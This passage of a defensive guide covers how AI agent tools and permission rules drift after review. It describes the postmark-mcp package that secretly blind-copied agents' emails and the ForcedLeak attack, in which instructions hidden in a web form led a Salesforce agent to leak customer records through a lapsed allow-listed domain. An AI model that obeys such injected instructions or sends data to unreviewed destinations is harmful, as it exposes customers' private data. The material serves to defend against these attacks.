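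The moves to another host are more serious. In 370 cases, the server kept its registered name but its traffic went to a different host. A rule that permits the server by name would still permit it, and the agent's data would go to a machine that nobody had reviewed. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations, but adds that neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

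These shares leave out the 59% of servers with only one version, since there was nothing to compare. Across the whole registry, about 21% of servers had changed and 1.7% had moved host. The median server has one star on GitHub, so the results may not apply to connectors from large vendors.

None of the 72,606 records contains a tool definition, which is the largest gap in the census. A developer could add a field for blind copies to an email tool without changing the registry record. The census therefore misses the changes that matter most to a rule about tools or arguments, and total instability is probably higher than 51.1%.

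Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day. That conclusion seems too strong, because the figure appears to count from a server's first publication, and many users install a server long after that. Frequent corrections on the first day don't show how often an established server changes.

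Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding. However, the scanner was often wrong, and a manual check confirmed only 165 of 294 findings, a pooled precision of 0.56. These errors don't affect the counts of changes, which come from comparing registry records, but they make the link between change and weakness less certain. The link is still plausible, since a careless developer might well cause both.

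### How much of a tool list survives

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, examined the tool definitions that the registry leaves out. They followed 515 servers through 9,273 published versions with 6,436 distinct tools. Between each server's first and latest versions, developers modified 32.5% of the initial tools and removed 22.1%. The servers' histories differ in length, so these shares can't be converted into a monthly or yearly rate.

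As an illustration, suppose a scope names 20 tools, all from first versions, and they fare like the average tool in the sample:

- 20 × 0.325 = 6.5 tools have changed, so the team has to read six or seven entries again.
- 20 × 0.221 = 4.4 tools have gone, so four or five entries are meaningless.
- About nine tools remain as they were.

This calculation isn't a forecast for any real team. One update can change everything a server offers, so a team that takes all 20 tools from one server might see nearly all of them change, or none. Many changes only reword a description. The calculation also omits new tools, although Liu and colleagues found that the average server gained tools over time.

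Even rewording a tool's description can make a limit on its arguments block legitimate calls. In one example, an agent looks up trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original description, the agent gave the ticket tool city names and found all the trains. When a new description mentioned that another tool could supply station codes, the agent used codes instead and searched only one pair of stations. The ticket tool still accepted city names, but a limit that allowed only listed city names would have refused the new calls.

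This example comes from an experiment on how agents cope with changed tools. A language model rewrote the tools of 123 servers over five rounds, with instructions to keep the original functions working. Agents then attempted 201 tasks, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. These are the scores for three models from early 2026:

| Model | Original tools | After five rounds of changes |
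|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 |

Added tools and rewritten descriptions did the most harm, while removing a tool made little difference. Newer models may adapt better, but a team whose agent starts failing after an update may still assume that a rule has become too narrow. The team should check the log for refused calls before widening the rule, since the new tools may have confused the model.

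Liu and colleagues also tested weekly whether remotely hosted servers responded. The share that responded fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. When a server stops responding, the rules written for it no longer apply to anything, and a replacement that someone connects in a hurry may have no rules.

### A hidden recipient in postmark-mcp

Postmark sends email for other companies' software. In September 2025, someone published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The package let agents send mail through Postmark, but Postmark had nothing to do with it. According to Postmark's *Security Alert*, the publisher built trust over 15 versions, then added code to version 1.0.16 that secretly sent a blind copy of each email to an outside server.

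The security company Koi, which found the code, says the publisher had copied Postmark's own MCP server from GitHub and added one line, which was the only change in that version. The agent asked the tool to email Dana, Dana received the email, and the tool reported success.

A check on the tool call's arguments would have passed all of these emails, because the call named only permitted recipients and the package added the extra one after the check. A domain limit on the mailbox, enforced by the mail service, would have stopped the blind copy. Pinning the package to a reviewed version would have kept out the new line of code. Acme's connector is exposed in the same way if it sends mail through somebody else's package.

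The Postmark-MCP package's fifteen clean versions were no evidence that anyone had used it for long. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the package appeared on 15 September and the malicious version on 17 September. These dates suggest a much quicker change than the general pattern Koi describes, in which a tool works for months before it turns bad.

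Koi estimated that the package copied 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi started with 1,500 weekly downloads, assumed that a fifth were in use, and guessed how many emails each organisation sent. The figure is weak evidence of the real damage, because Koi itself calls it a guess and sells software that detects such packages.

OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, has marked the package as malicious from version 1.0.16 since 26 September, nine days after that version appeared. The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch. As Koi points out, that didn't remove the copies people had already installed, which could go on sending mail to the same address.

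### An approved domain that lapsed

ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce agents, began with an allow-list entry that had once been safe. The company Noma Security reported it to Salesforce in July 2025. Noma's account, which Martin (2025), in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*, quotes at length, describes these steps:

1. An outsider fills in a company's public contact form and hides instructions in the description field. The form stores the text in the company's customer database.
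2. An employee asks the agent about the new contact.
3. The agent follows the hidden instructions as well as the employee's question, and retrieves other customers' details.
4. The agent's answer contains an image whose web address carries those details, and the employee's browser requests the image.

Salesforce had a content security policy, like the one Microsoft used against EchoLeak, to stop the last step. The policy's approved sites included my-salesforce-cms.com, but that domain's registration had expired, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that anyone could buy it for as little as $5. Noma's researchers registered it and received the data in their server's log.

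Willison notes in *ForcedLeak* that the entry was a wildcard covering every subdomain. The wildcard probably made little difference, because whoever owns a domain controls all the names under it. If Salesforce had listed one exact address on the domain, the researchers could have used that address. A wildcard is more dangerous while the company still owns the domain, because an attacker might gain control of a single forgotten subdomain.

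The tests in the previous section could easily have missed this flaw. An image from an unlisted site would have failed to load both before and after the domain lapsed, because the policy was enforcing its list correctly. Somebody had to check who owned each domain on the list to find the error. Customers couldn't correct the entry themselves, since the list belonged to Salesforce.

Salesforce regained control of the domain and corrected its list. On 8 September 2025 it also began enforcing Trusted URLs, a control that keeps agents from sending output to unapproved addresses. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption. A limit that had been too wide could therefore become too narrow for some customers as soon as enforcement began. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities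 in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that in August 2026 Salesforce fixed a flaw that allowed the new control to be bypassed.

A domain that a company lists but never owned can also become unsafe. Developers often put a made-up domain in sample code, and a stranger can register it if it isn't one of the names reserved for examples. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that such domains appeared in 349 agent skills (packaged instructions for agents) and in 359,000 files on GitHub. Teams should remove sample domains from a template's allow-list before using it.

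### A control that disappears

The retired ChatGPT feature that copied Google Drive files let administrators choose which shared drives to include or exclude. Suppose Acme included only the Checkout project's drive. The feature didn't copy the finance drive, and someone at Acme wrote in the security handbook that ChatGPT couldn't access it.

Members now connect their own Drive accounts for live access instead. The old list specified which files to copy, so it doesn't limit what ChatGPT can open live. If Dana's account can open the finance drive, ChatGPT may be able to open it for her, even though nobody at Acme changed a setting and the handbook still says it can't. OpenAI therefore tells administrators not to rely on "former sync selections or indexing status alone" to verify live access, and to review each app's current content restrictions instead.

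For Drive, those restrictions exist only in Enterprise workspaces where OpenAI has made them available. A company that has them must enter its choices again, and any other company has to set the limit in Google Drive itself or do without the app.

A withdrawn control is hard to notice because it causes no refused calls or errors. Finance staff won't complain that ChatGPT can read their drive unless they see its contents in an answer. Testing the old feature can't reveal the problem either, because the feature no longer exists. The team has to ask the agent for a decoy file in the finance drive, as it would to test any other limit.

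### Attacks, neglect and ordinary maintenance

The publisher of postmark-mcp set out to steal email. At Salesforce, a domain lapsed but its entry stayed on the list, apparently through neglect. OpenAI retired a feature, as software companies often do. In each case, customers' limits could become wrong without any customer changing a rule.

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, treats a malicious change after review as a separate threat, called a "rug pull". It notes that MCP doesn't require servers to prove their identity cryptographically. A client trusts a server because of its web address or its location on the computer, which can stay the same when the code changes.

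Ordinary maintenance is almost certainly a far more common cause of tool changes than attacks are. Kraishan's scanner searched tool descriptions on 14,353 servers for hidden instructions to the model and found none. It would have missed disguised instructions, though, and none of its eight categories covers a hidden recipient like the one in postmark-mcp. Even so, a team that treated every rewritten description as an attack would get so many false alarms that it would soon stop reading them.

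The right response depends on the cause. After ordinary maintenance, the team reads the notice and corrects the rule. After a malicious change, the rule may not need correcting, because the tool is what changed. Postmark told people who had used the fake package to remove it, check their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email. After a domain lapses, the team has to remove its entry from the rule, then search the logs for anything the agent sent there after the registration expired.

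## Keeping the limits correct after deployment

Vendors will go on changing their tools, so Acme's team needs a routine for noticing changes and deciding what to do about them:

1. Record who owns each rule and why the rule exists.
2. Detect changes in the tools, the services and the organisation.
3. Classify each change by whether it could let the agent read, alter or send more than before.
4. Retest the rules and tasks that the change affects.
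5. Approve the change, or refuse it and keep the previous version running where that is possible.
6. Remove rules and permissions that have expired or that nobody uses.

Acme's record might contain these entries:

| Rule | Reason | Owner | Check again when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email only addresses at acme.example | Tickets contain customers' details | Checkout team lead | The domain is due for renewal, or the mail package changes |
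| Post only in #checkout | Everyone in the channel may read Checkout tickets | Checkout team lead | Someone adds a guest or opens the channel |
| Turn off link previews | A preview can send data to an outside site | The connector's developer | Slack changes how programs post messages |
| Open images attached to tickets | Trial, because summaries left out error screenshots | The connector's developer | 31 March, when the exception ends |

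The record for each limit names a role as the owner, since people change jobs. It also gives the reason for the limit, which helps a later owner with cases the author didn't foresee. If the record said only "post in #checkout", a new team lead couldn't tell whether adding a channel for suppliers would do any harm.

A nightly script can detect changes by comparing each server's tool definitions with a saved copy. It should also check when listed domains expire and who belongs to listed channels, because tool definitions don't contain that information. A sudden rise in refused calls is another sign that something has changed.

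OpenAI's *Connect and test your plugin* recommends that developers rerun a fixed set of requests whenever a tool's name, description or arguments change. The set includes direct and indirect requests, follow-ups, actions that need approval, and requests that shouldn't call any tool. Acme would add its forbidden calls to the set.

A permission that looks unused in May might be needed for a quarterly report, so the team can suspend it for a full quarter before deleting it. Temporary exceptions should expire automatically on their end date, so the connector stores that date with the rule.

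### What happens to new actions

ChatGPT administrators can decide in advance what happens when an app gains new actions:

| Setting | New read action | New write action | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enable all new actions | On at once | On at once | The agent can change or send data through a tool that nobody at the company has reviewed |
| Only enable new read actions | On at once | Off | The agent may read a kind of record that nobody considered |
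| Disable new actions | Off | Off | Somebody has to review each action, and work stops if a vendor replaces an old action with a new one |

An administrator can accidentally set an app's future actions to be enabled automatically. According to OpenAI's whitepaper, selecting all of an app's read and write actions also preselects the automatic enabling of future ones, and selecting only the read actions does the same for future read actions. An administrator who approves everything on the current list therefore also approves actions added later, unless they change the setting.

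Narrow service permissions reduce the risk from new actions, because an action that needs a permission nobody has granted can't run, whatever the ChatGPT setting. But a broad permission such as gmail.modify already covers many actions that a vendor might add.

Acme should keep new actions in any ready-made connector disabled until someone has reviewed them. Its assistant has a fixed job, so Acme loses little by waiting. Enabling new read actions without a review is reasonable for an assistant that can't send data out and whose account can open only material that all its users may see.

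### Frozen definitions and live servers

A client can save a copy of each tool's definition at review and keep showing the model that copy. ChatGPT does this for custom MCP servers, which companies connect themselves. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, the "frozen" snapshot stays in use until an administrator refreshes it. After a refresh, new actions are off by default, and the administrator sees any changes to existing ones.

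A snapshot freezes only the tool's definition. Every call still goes to the live server, where the developer can change the code at any time. Suppose a company approves an email tool with one recipient field. If the developer adds a field for blind copies, the model won't have it until the next refresh. But if the developer makes the server copy every message to a second address, as the publisher of postmark-mcp did in its package, the mail leaks even though the snapshot still matches the tool's definition.

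Freezing can also stop a tool from working. A new optional field usually causes no trouble, but if the server starts to require a field that the snapshot lacks, calls can fail until an administrator refreshes the snapshot. ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators that an app needs review. Shay-NoodleSeed complains in *MCP App updates / notification* that users have to reconnect after an update but aren't told to, so they assume the app is broken.

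#### The rule for published plugins

OpenAI changed its rule for plugins in its public directory between August and November 2026, and older pages still describe the previous rule. On 19 August, OpenAI's *Submit plugins* required developers to submit a new version for review before a changed definition could reach users. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez found that even a small change to one description didn't appear. A developer in the forum thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* waited about two weeks for approval.

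By 5 November, OpenAI had introduced automatic updates. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* says that OpenAI now scans each published server daily, and OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* explains what happens next:

| Change on the server | What users get |
|---|---|
| A tool disappears | OpenAI removes it as soon as a scan detects the deletion |
| A new tool appears | The tool becomes available after it passes automated checks |
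| A definition changes | The old definition stays until the new one passes |

Custom servers still need a manual refresh. For published plugins, the snapshot now holds changes until they pass OpenAI's checks. The server's code can change before any scan, and OpenAI doesn't keep a copy of that code.

The automated checks can't take account of Acme's own scope, so OpenAI may accept a tool that emails customers even if Acme forbids it. The setting for new actions can hold back such a tool, but, as OpenAI describes it, doesn't cover changes to the definition of an action that is already on. A company that wants to review those changes too could connect the vendor's server as a custom one, though this takes more work.

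A published plugin can't switch to a server with a different hostname, so a developer who wants to change hostnames has to submit a new plugin. This restriction addresses the moves to another host that Kraishan counted in the MCP registry.

### Pinning by version and by hash

When a package runs on the company's own machines, the team can pin its code as well as its definition, so that the computer accepts only the version that somebody reviewed.

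The publisher chooses the version number, so altered code can carry the old one. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different hash. If the team saves the hash when it reviews the code, its installer can reject code that has changed since then.

Teams can hash tool definitions too. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, describe an earlier proposal called ETDI that stores the version and hash of each approved definition. If a definition changes, it needs new approval.

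| What the team pins | What this blocks | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| The package's version | The release of postmark-mcp that added the blind copy | The code, if a source serves different files under the same number |
| The package's hash | Any change to the package's own files | Other libraries that the installer downloads with it |
| Hashes of the package and all its libraries | Changes in those libraries | The remote service that the package contacts |
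| The tool definition's hash | A new field or a reworded description | The code behind the definition |

DBHub, an MCP server for databases, shows why the last row matters. In read-only mode, release 0.22.2 let a call change the database, while release 0.22.6 blocked the same call. Kim and Kang use this difference as an example of a change that comparing definitions can't detect.

It also shows a drawback of pinning, because a team that had pinned 0.22.2 would have kept the flaw until somebody approved the fix. Teams that pin versions therefore need someone to read security notices, and a faster review for updates that repair a flaw.

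### Checking what a tool returns

A team can also test whether a tool still gives the answers it gave at review. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests to 59 read-only tools on 16 public MCP servers over eleven weeks. The answers from seven tools drifted beyond their usual variation, although every server's recorded version stayed the same.

Most of these changes were harmless. Three came from weather tools returning updated weather data. Three others came from tools that worded their error messages differently after a reinstall, because a toolkit they shared accepted a wide range of versions of another library. The seventh came from a tool that recommends AWS documentation, whose answers moved steadily further from the originals for 55 days. Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice. Their sample covers only free, read-only servers, so it can't show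 how common such changes are in general, but it does show that pinning a tool's version doesn't guarantee that its behaviour stays the same.

Their system, ProbeID, checks behaviour directly:

1. When the team approves a tool, ProbeID sends it test requests, up to 512 in the main experiment, and stores the answers.
2. It removes details that always vary, such as timestamps.
3. Before the agent uses the tool, ProbeID repeats a random selection of the requests. It scores each new answer from 0 (the same as before) to 1 (entirely different).
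4. If the average score is above a threshold, it refuses the tool.

The threshold is

s + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

Here s is the tool's usual variation, m is the number of requests and δ is the accepted risk of error, which the researchers set at 0.05. For a tool that normally never varies, the threshold is 0.24 with 32 requests and 0.06 with 512. If each answer is scored as right or wrong, a tool that is wrong 5% of the time will usually pass a check with 32 requests, and often one with 512. With a single request the threshold is 1.36, which no score can exceed, so the check accepts any tool. In the researchers' test, a check of up to 32 requests rejected three of the seven drifting tools. Three of the four it accepted had only one stored request.

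#### The changed-server test

Chen and colleagues tested whether the check protects an agent by running 16 tasks that used calculators, unit converters and similar tools. They replaced four servers with versions that had identical descriptions but sometimes returned wrong values. Afterwards they repeated each call on the original server to identify the wrong answers.

| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
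|---|---|---|
| Calls with corrupted answers | 93 of 1,476 (6.3%) | 20 of 1,159 (1.7%) |
| Tasks with at least one corrupted answer | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |

All 20 remaining errors came from two tools whose test requests never triggered the changed behaviour. One of the tools computes a property of a stored matrix. Its test requests named matrices that didn't exist, so both versions of the tool correctly responded that the matrix couldn't be found. More requests of the same kind wouldn't have revealed the change.

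The benchmark recorded every task as successful with and without ProbeID, so by that measure the 102 refusals didn't prevent any task from being completed. But it also recorded success when the agent had received wrong values, so it is a poor measure of the harm from either refusals or wrong values. Refusals could well stop work at a company that has no substitute for the refused tool.

The clearer drawback is the extra traffic. With the full set of requests, ProbeID made 126,428 test calls, about 96 for each call the agent attempted. A smaller version checked only whether each answer was identical and used at most 32 requests per check. It made 8,412 test calls and left 22 corrupted answers, nearly the same result as the full version. In the control runs with unchanged servers, neither version refused a call.

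ProbeID suits tools that look things up or calculate. A test request to an email tool would send an email, so the team would need a test copy of the service. ProbeID also compares only what a tool returns, so it would have missed the blind copies from postmark-mcp, where the tool returned its usual success message. Acme can check its ticket system with a few repeated searches, but for email it should rely on the mail service's domain limit and inspect what its test mailbox sent.

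### Calls that wait while a release changes

A tool can also change after the model writes a call but before the call runs. If the call needs approval, that gap may last hours.

Kim and Kang found a clear example in GitHub's MCP server. Releases 1.3 and 1.4 both accept a call that creates a repository and gives only its name, but the repository is public by default in 1.3 and private in 1.4. Suppose the model writes the call under 1.4 and a person approves a private repository. If an engineer rolls back to 1.3 because of a bug in 1.4 before the call runs, the same call is still valid but creates a public repository.

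They reproduced this with real releases, using local programs that recorded the requests instead of creating anything on GitHub. In a separate test with OpenAI's Codex, an invented tool's default recipient changed while calls were waiting for permission. All 12 waiting calls went to the new recipient, even though the server had sent a notice that its tool list had changed.

#### Formation-consistent dispatch

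Their remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, ties a call to the release for which the model wrote it:

1. When the model writes a call, the host saves the call with the definition that the model saw and the identity of the release behind it.
2. A checking program works out what the call would do under one named replacement release. If every effect stays within what the call was allowed to do, the host records that release as a permitted substitute.
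3. The gateway runs the call on the original release if that is still available. It uses the substitute only after the original has completely shut down.
4. If neither is available, the gateway refuses the call. The model has to write a new one, and a person may have to approve it.

Once a call is waiting, nobody can add a substitute to it. If a deployment might send traffic to the wrong copy of the software, a final check just before the action confirms which release is running.

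The second step depends on this chain:

actual effects ⊆ predicted effects ⊆ permitted effects

The program checks that all the predicted effects are permitted, but it can't prove that the prediction includes everything the release will do. Whether the prediction is complete depends on a person who has studied the tool's source code and described which parts matter.

Kim and Kang compared four policies on six waiting calls, after release 1.4 had shut down and only 1.3 remained. Three calls explicitly asked for a private repository, and three left the setting out:

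| Policy | Calls that asked for "private" | Calls that left it out | Public repositories requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only the exact release | 0 of 3 ran | 0 of 3 ran | 0 |
| Refuse the other release for all calls | 0 of 3 ran | 0 of 3 ran | 0 |
| Allow the other release for all calls | 3 of 3 ran | 3 of 3 ran | 3 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 ran | 0 of 3 ran | 0 |

The six calls are two calls, each made three times, so the comparison shows that the design works as intended but not how often it would avoid an approval. In a broader test, the researchers' descriptions of four tools handled 29 of 32 official releases without changes. The other three contained reorganised code, and the system passed them to a person.

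The design assumes a trustworthy host and gateway, a correct register of which code is running, and access to the source code. A company that calls a vendor's remote server usually lacks the last two. Even when a company has both, somebody has to write and review a description for every tool.

Acme can avoid most of the trouble with less work. Its connector should set every option that affects privacy or recipients, as it already does for link previews. In the GitHub experiment, explicitly requesting a private repository produced one under both releases. Explicit options don't help when the code behind them changes, as it did in DBHub. The connector should also save its own version number and those of its packages with each waiting email, and ask for approval again if any of them has changed. Only a few emails wait for approval each day, so this would add few prompts.

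### Withdrawing access

Suppose Acme decides that an assistant in ChatGPT should no longer send email, and an administrator disables the sending action. Several things may outlast that change:

| What remains | Why it matters | How to end it |
|---|---|---|
| A running task | The program may still hold the old list of tools | Stop the task, and have the connector check current rules on every call |
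| A call waiting for approval | Someone may approve it after the change | Cancel it |
| An access token | A service may accept it until it expires | Revoke it, and use tokens that expire quickly |
| Consent at the service | The connected program still has permission to send | Remove the permission at Google or Microsoft |
| Data in conversations or notes | The agent can use it without opening the source again | Delete it, or close the conversation |

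The fourth row is easy to overlook. OpenAI treats a service's consent and ChatGPT's own action settings as separate checks, and says that changing the policy for new actions doesn't remove consent already given. If someone later turns the sending action back on, it may work without another consent screen.

OpenAI uses a longer-lived credential, called a refresh token, to create short-lived access tokens when it needs them. It discards each access token almost immediately, though it may cache some briefly. The OpenAI whitepaper lists typical events that lead the company to revoke and delete credentials: someone deletes the user, a user or administrator turns the app off, or the user loses permission at the service. The list doesn't include disabling a single action, so an administrator who wants the credential gone should disconnect the whole app and then check the service's own list of connected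 programs.

Removing consent can also affect other tools, since one Microsoft approval may cover several ChatGPT apps. For example, revoking a permission because of Outlook could stop something in Teams. Before revoking one, an administrator should read OpenAI's permission review, which shows which actions need each permission.

When access has to end urgently, Acme should first block the operation in its connector, which stops new calls from both old and new tasks. It can then cancel waiting calls, revoke tokens and consent, remove the account from the project or channel, and delete stored data. A call that has already reached the mail service may still go through. Kim and Kang's design deals with a similar gap by checking again for withdrawn permission just before the action, but this works only if the company controls that last step.

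The team then checks that access has been withdrawn by making a new request through the assistant and a direct call with the old credential, both of which should fail.

### How much change to refuse

Refusing every change until someone has reviewed it gives the strongest protection in theory. It suits an agent that can move money or publish code, because a day without the agent does less harm than one wrong action.

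For most teams it would cause two problems. Tools would stop working at times the vendor chose, as Shay-NoodleSeed's users found. The reviewer would also see mostly harmless edits. In Kraishan's census, about nine servers had a rewritten description for every one that had moved to another host. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. A reviewer with a weekly list may do better, because the testers were answering prompts in the middle of other work, but it would still be unwise to expect the reviewer to keep reading carefully after dozens of reworded descriptions.

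Accepting everything that passes a vendor's automated checks avoids both problems, but the vendor doesn't know the company's scope. Acme can instead decide by the type of change:

| Change | Decision |
|---|---|
| A reworded description or error message | Accept it if the usual tests pass and a quick look finds no new instructions to the model |
| A new tool | Leave it off until a task needs it |
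| A new argument | Refuse calls that use it, and let the tool's other calls run |
| A new default | Set the old value explicitly |
| A new host, publisher or service permission | Stop using the new version until the rule's owner approves it |
| A repair for a security flaw | Review it the same day |
| A withdrawn tool | Delete its rules |

Most of these decisions keep the agent working, because the team refuses the new part and continues to use the old one. This is easy with a pinned package and often possible with an argument. A remote server offers no old version to fall back on, so the team should decide in advance what to do if it has to disconnect one. Otherwise, whoever reviews a suspicious change will be under pressure to approve it. At Acme, someone could write the Checkout summary by hand for a few days.

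An emergency approval should expire after a few days, so that somebody has to review the change properly. The team can also test its reviewers occasionally by adding a BCC field to a harmless test tool and seeing whether anyone rejects the update.
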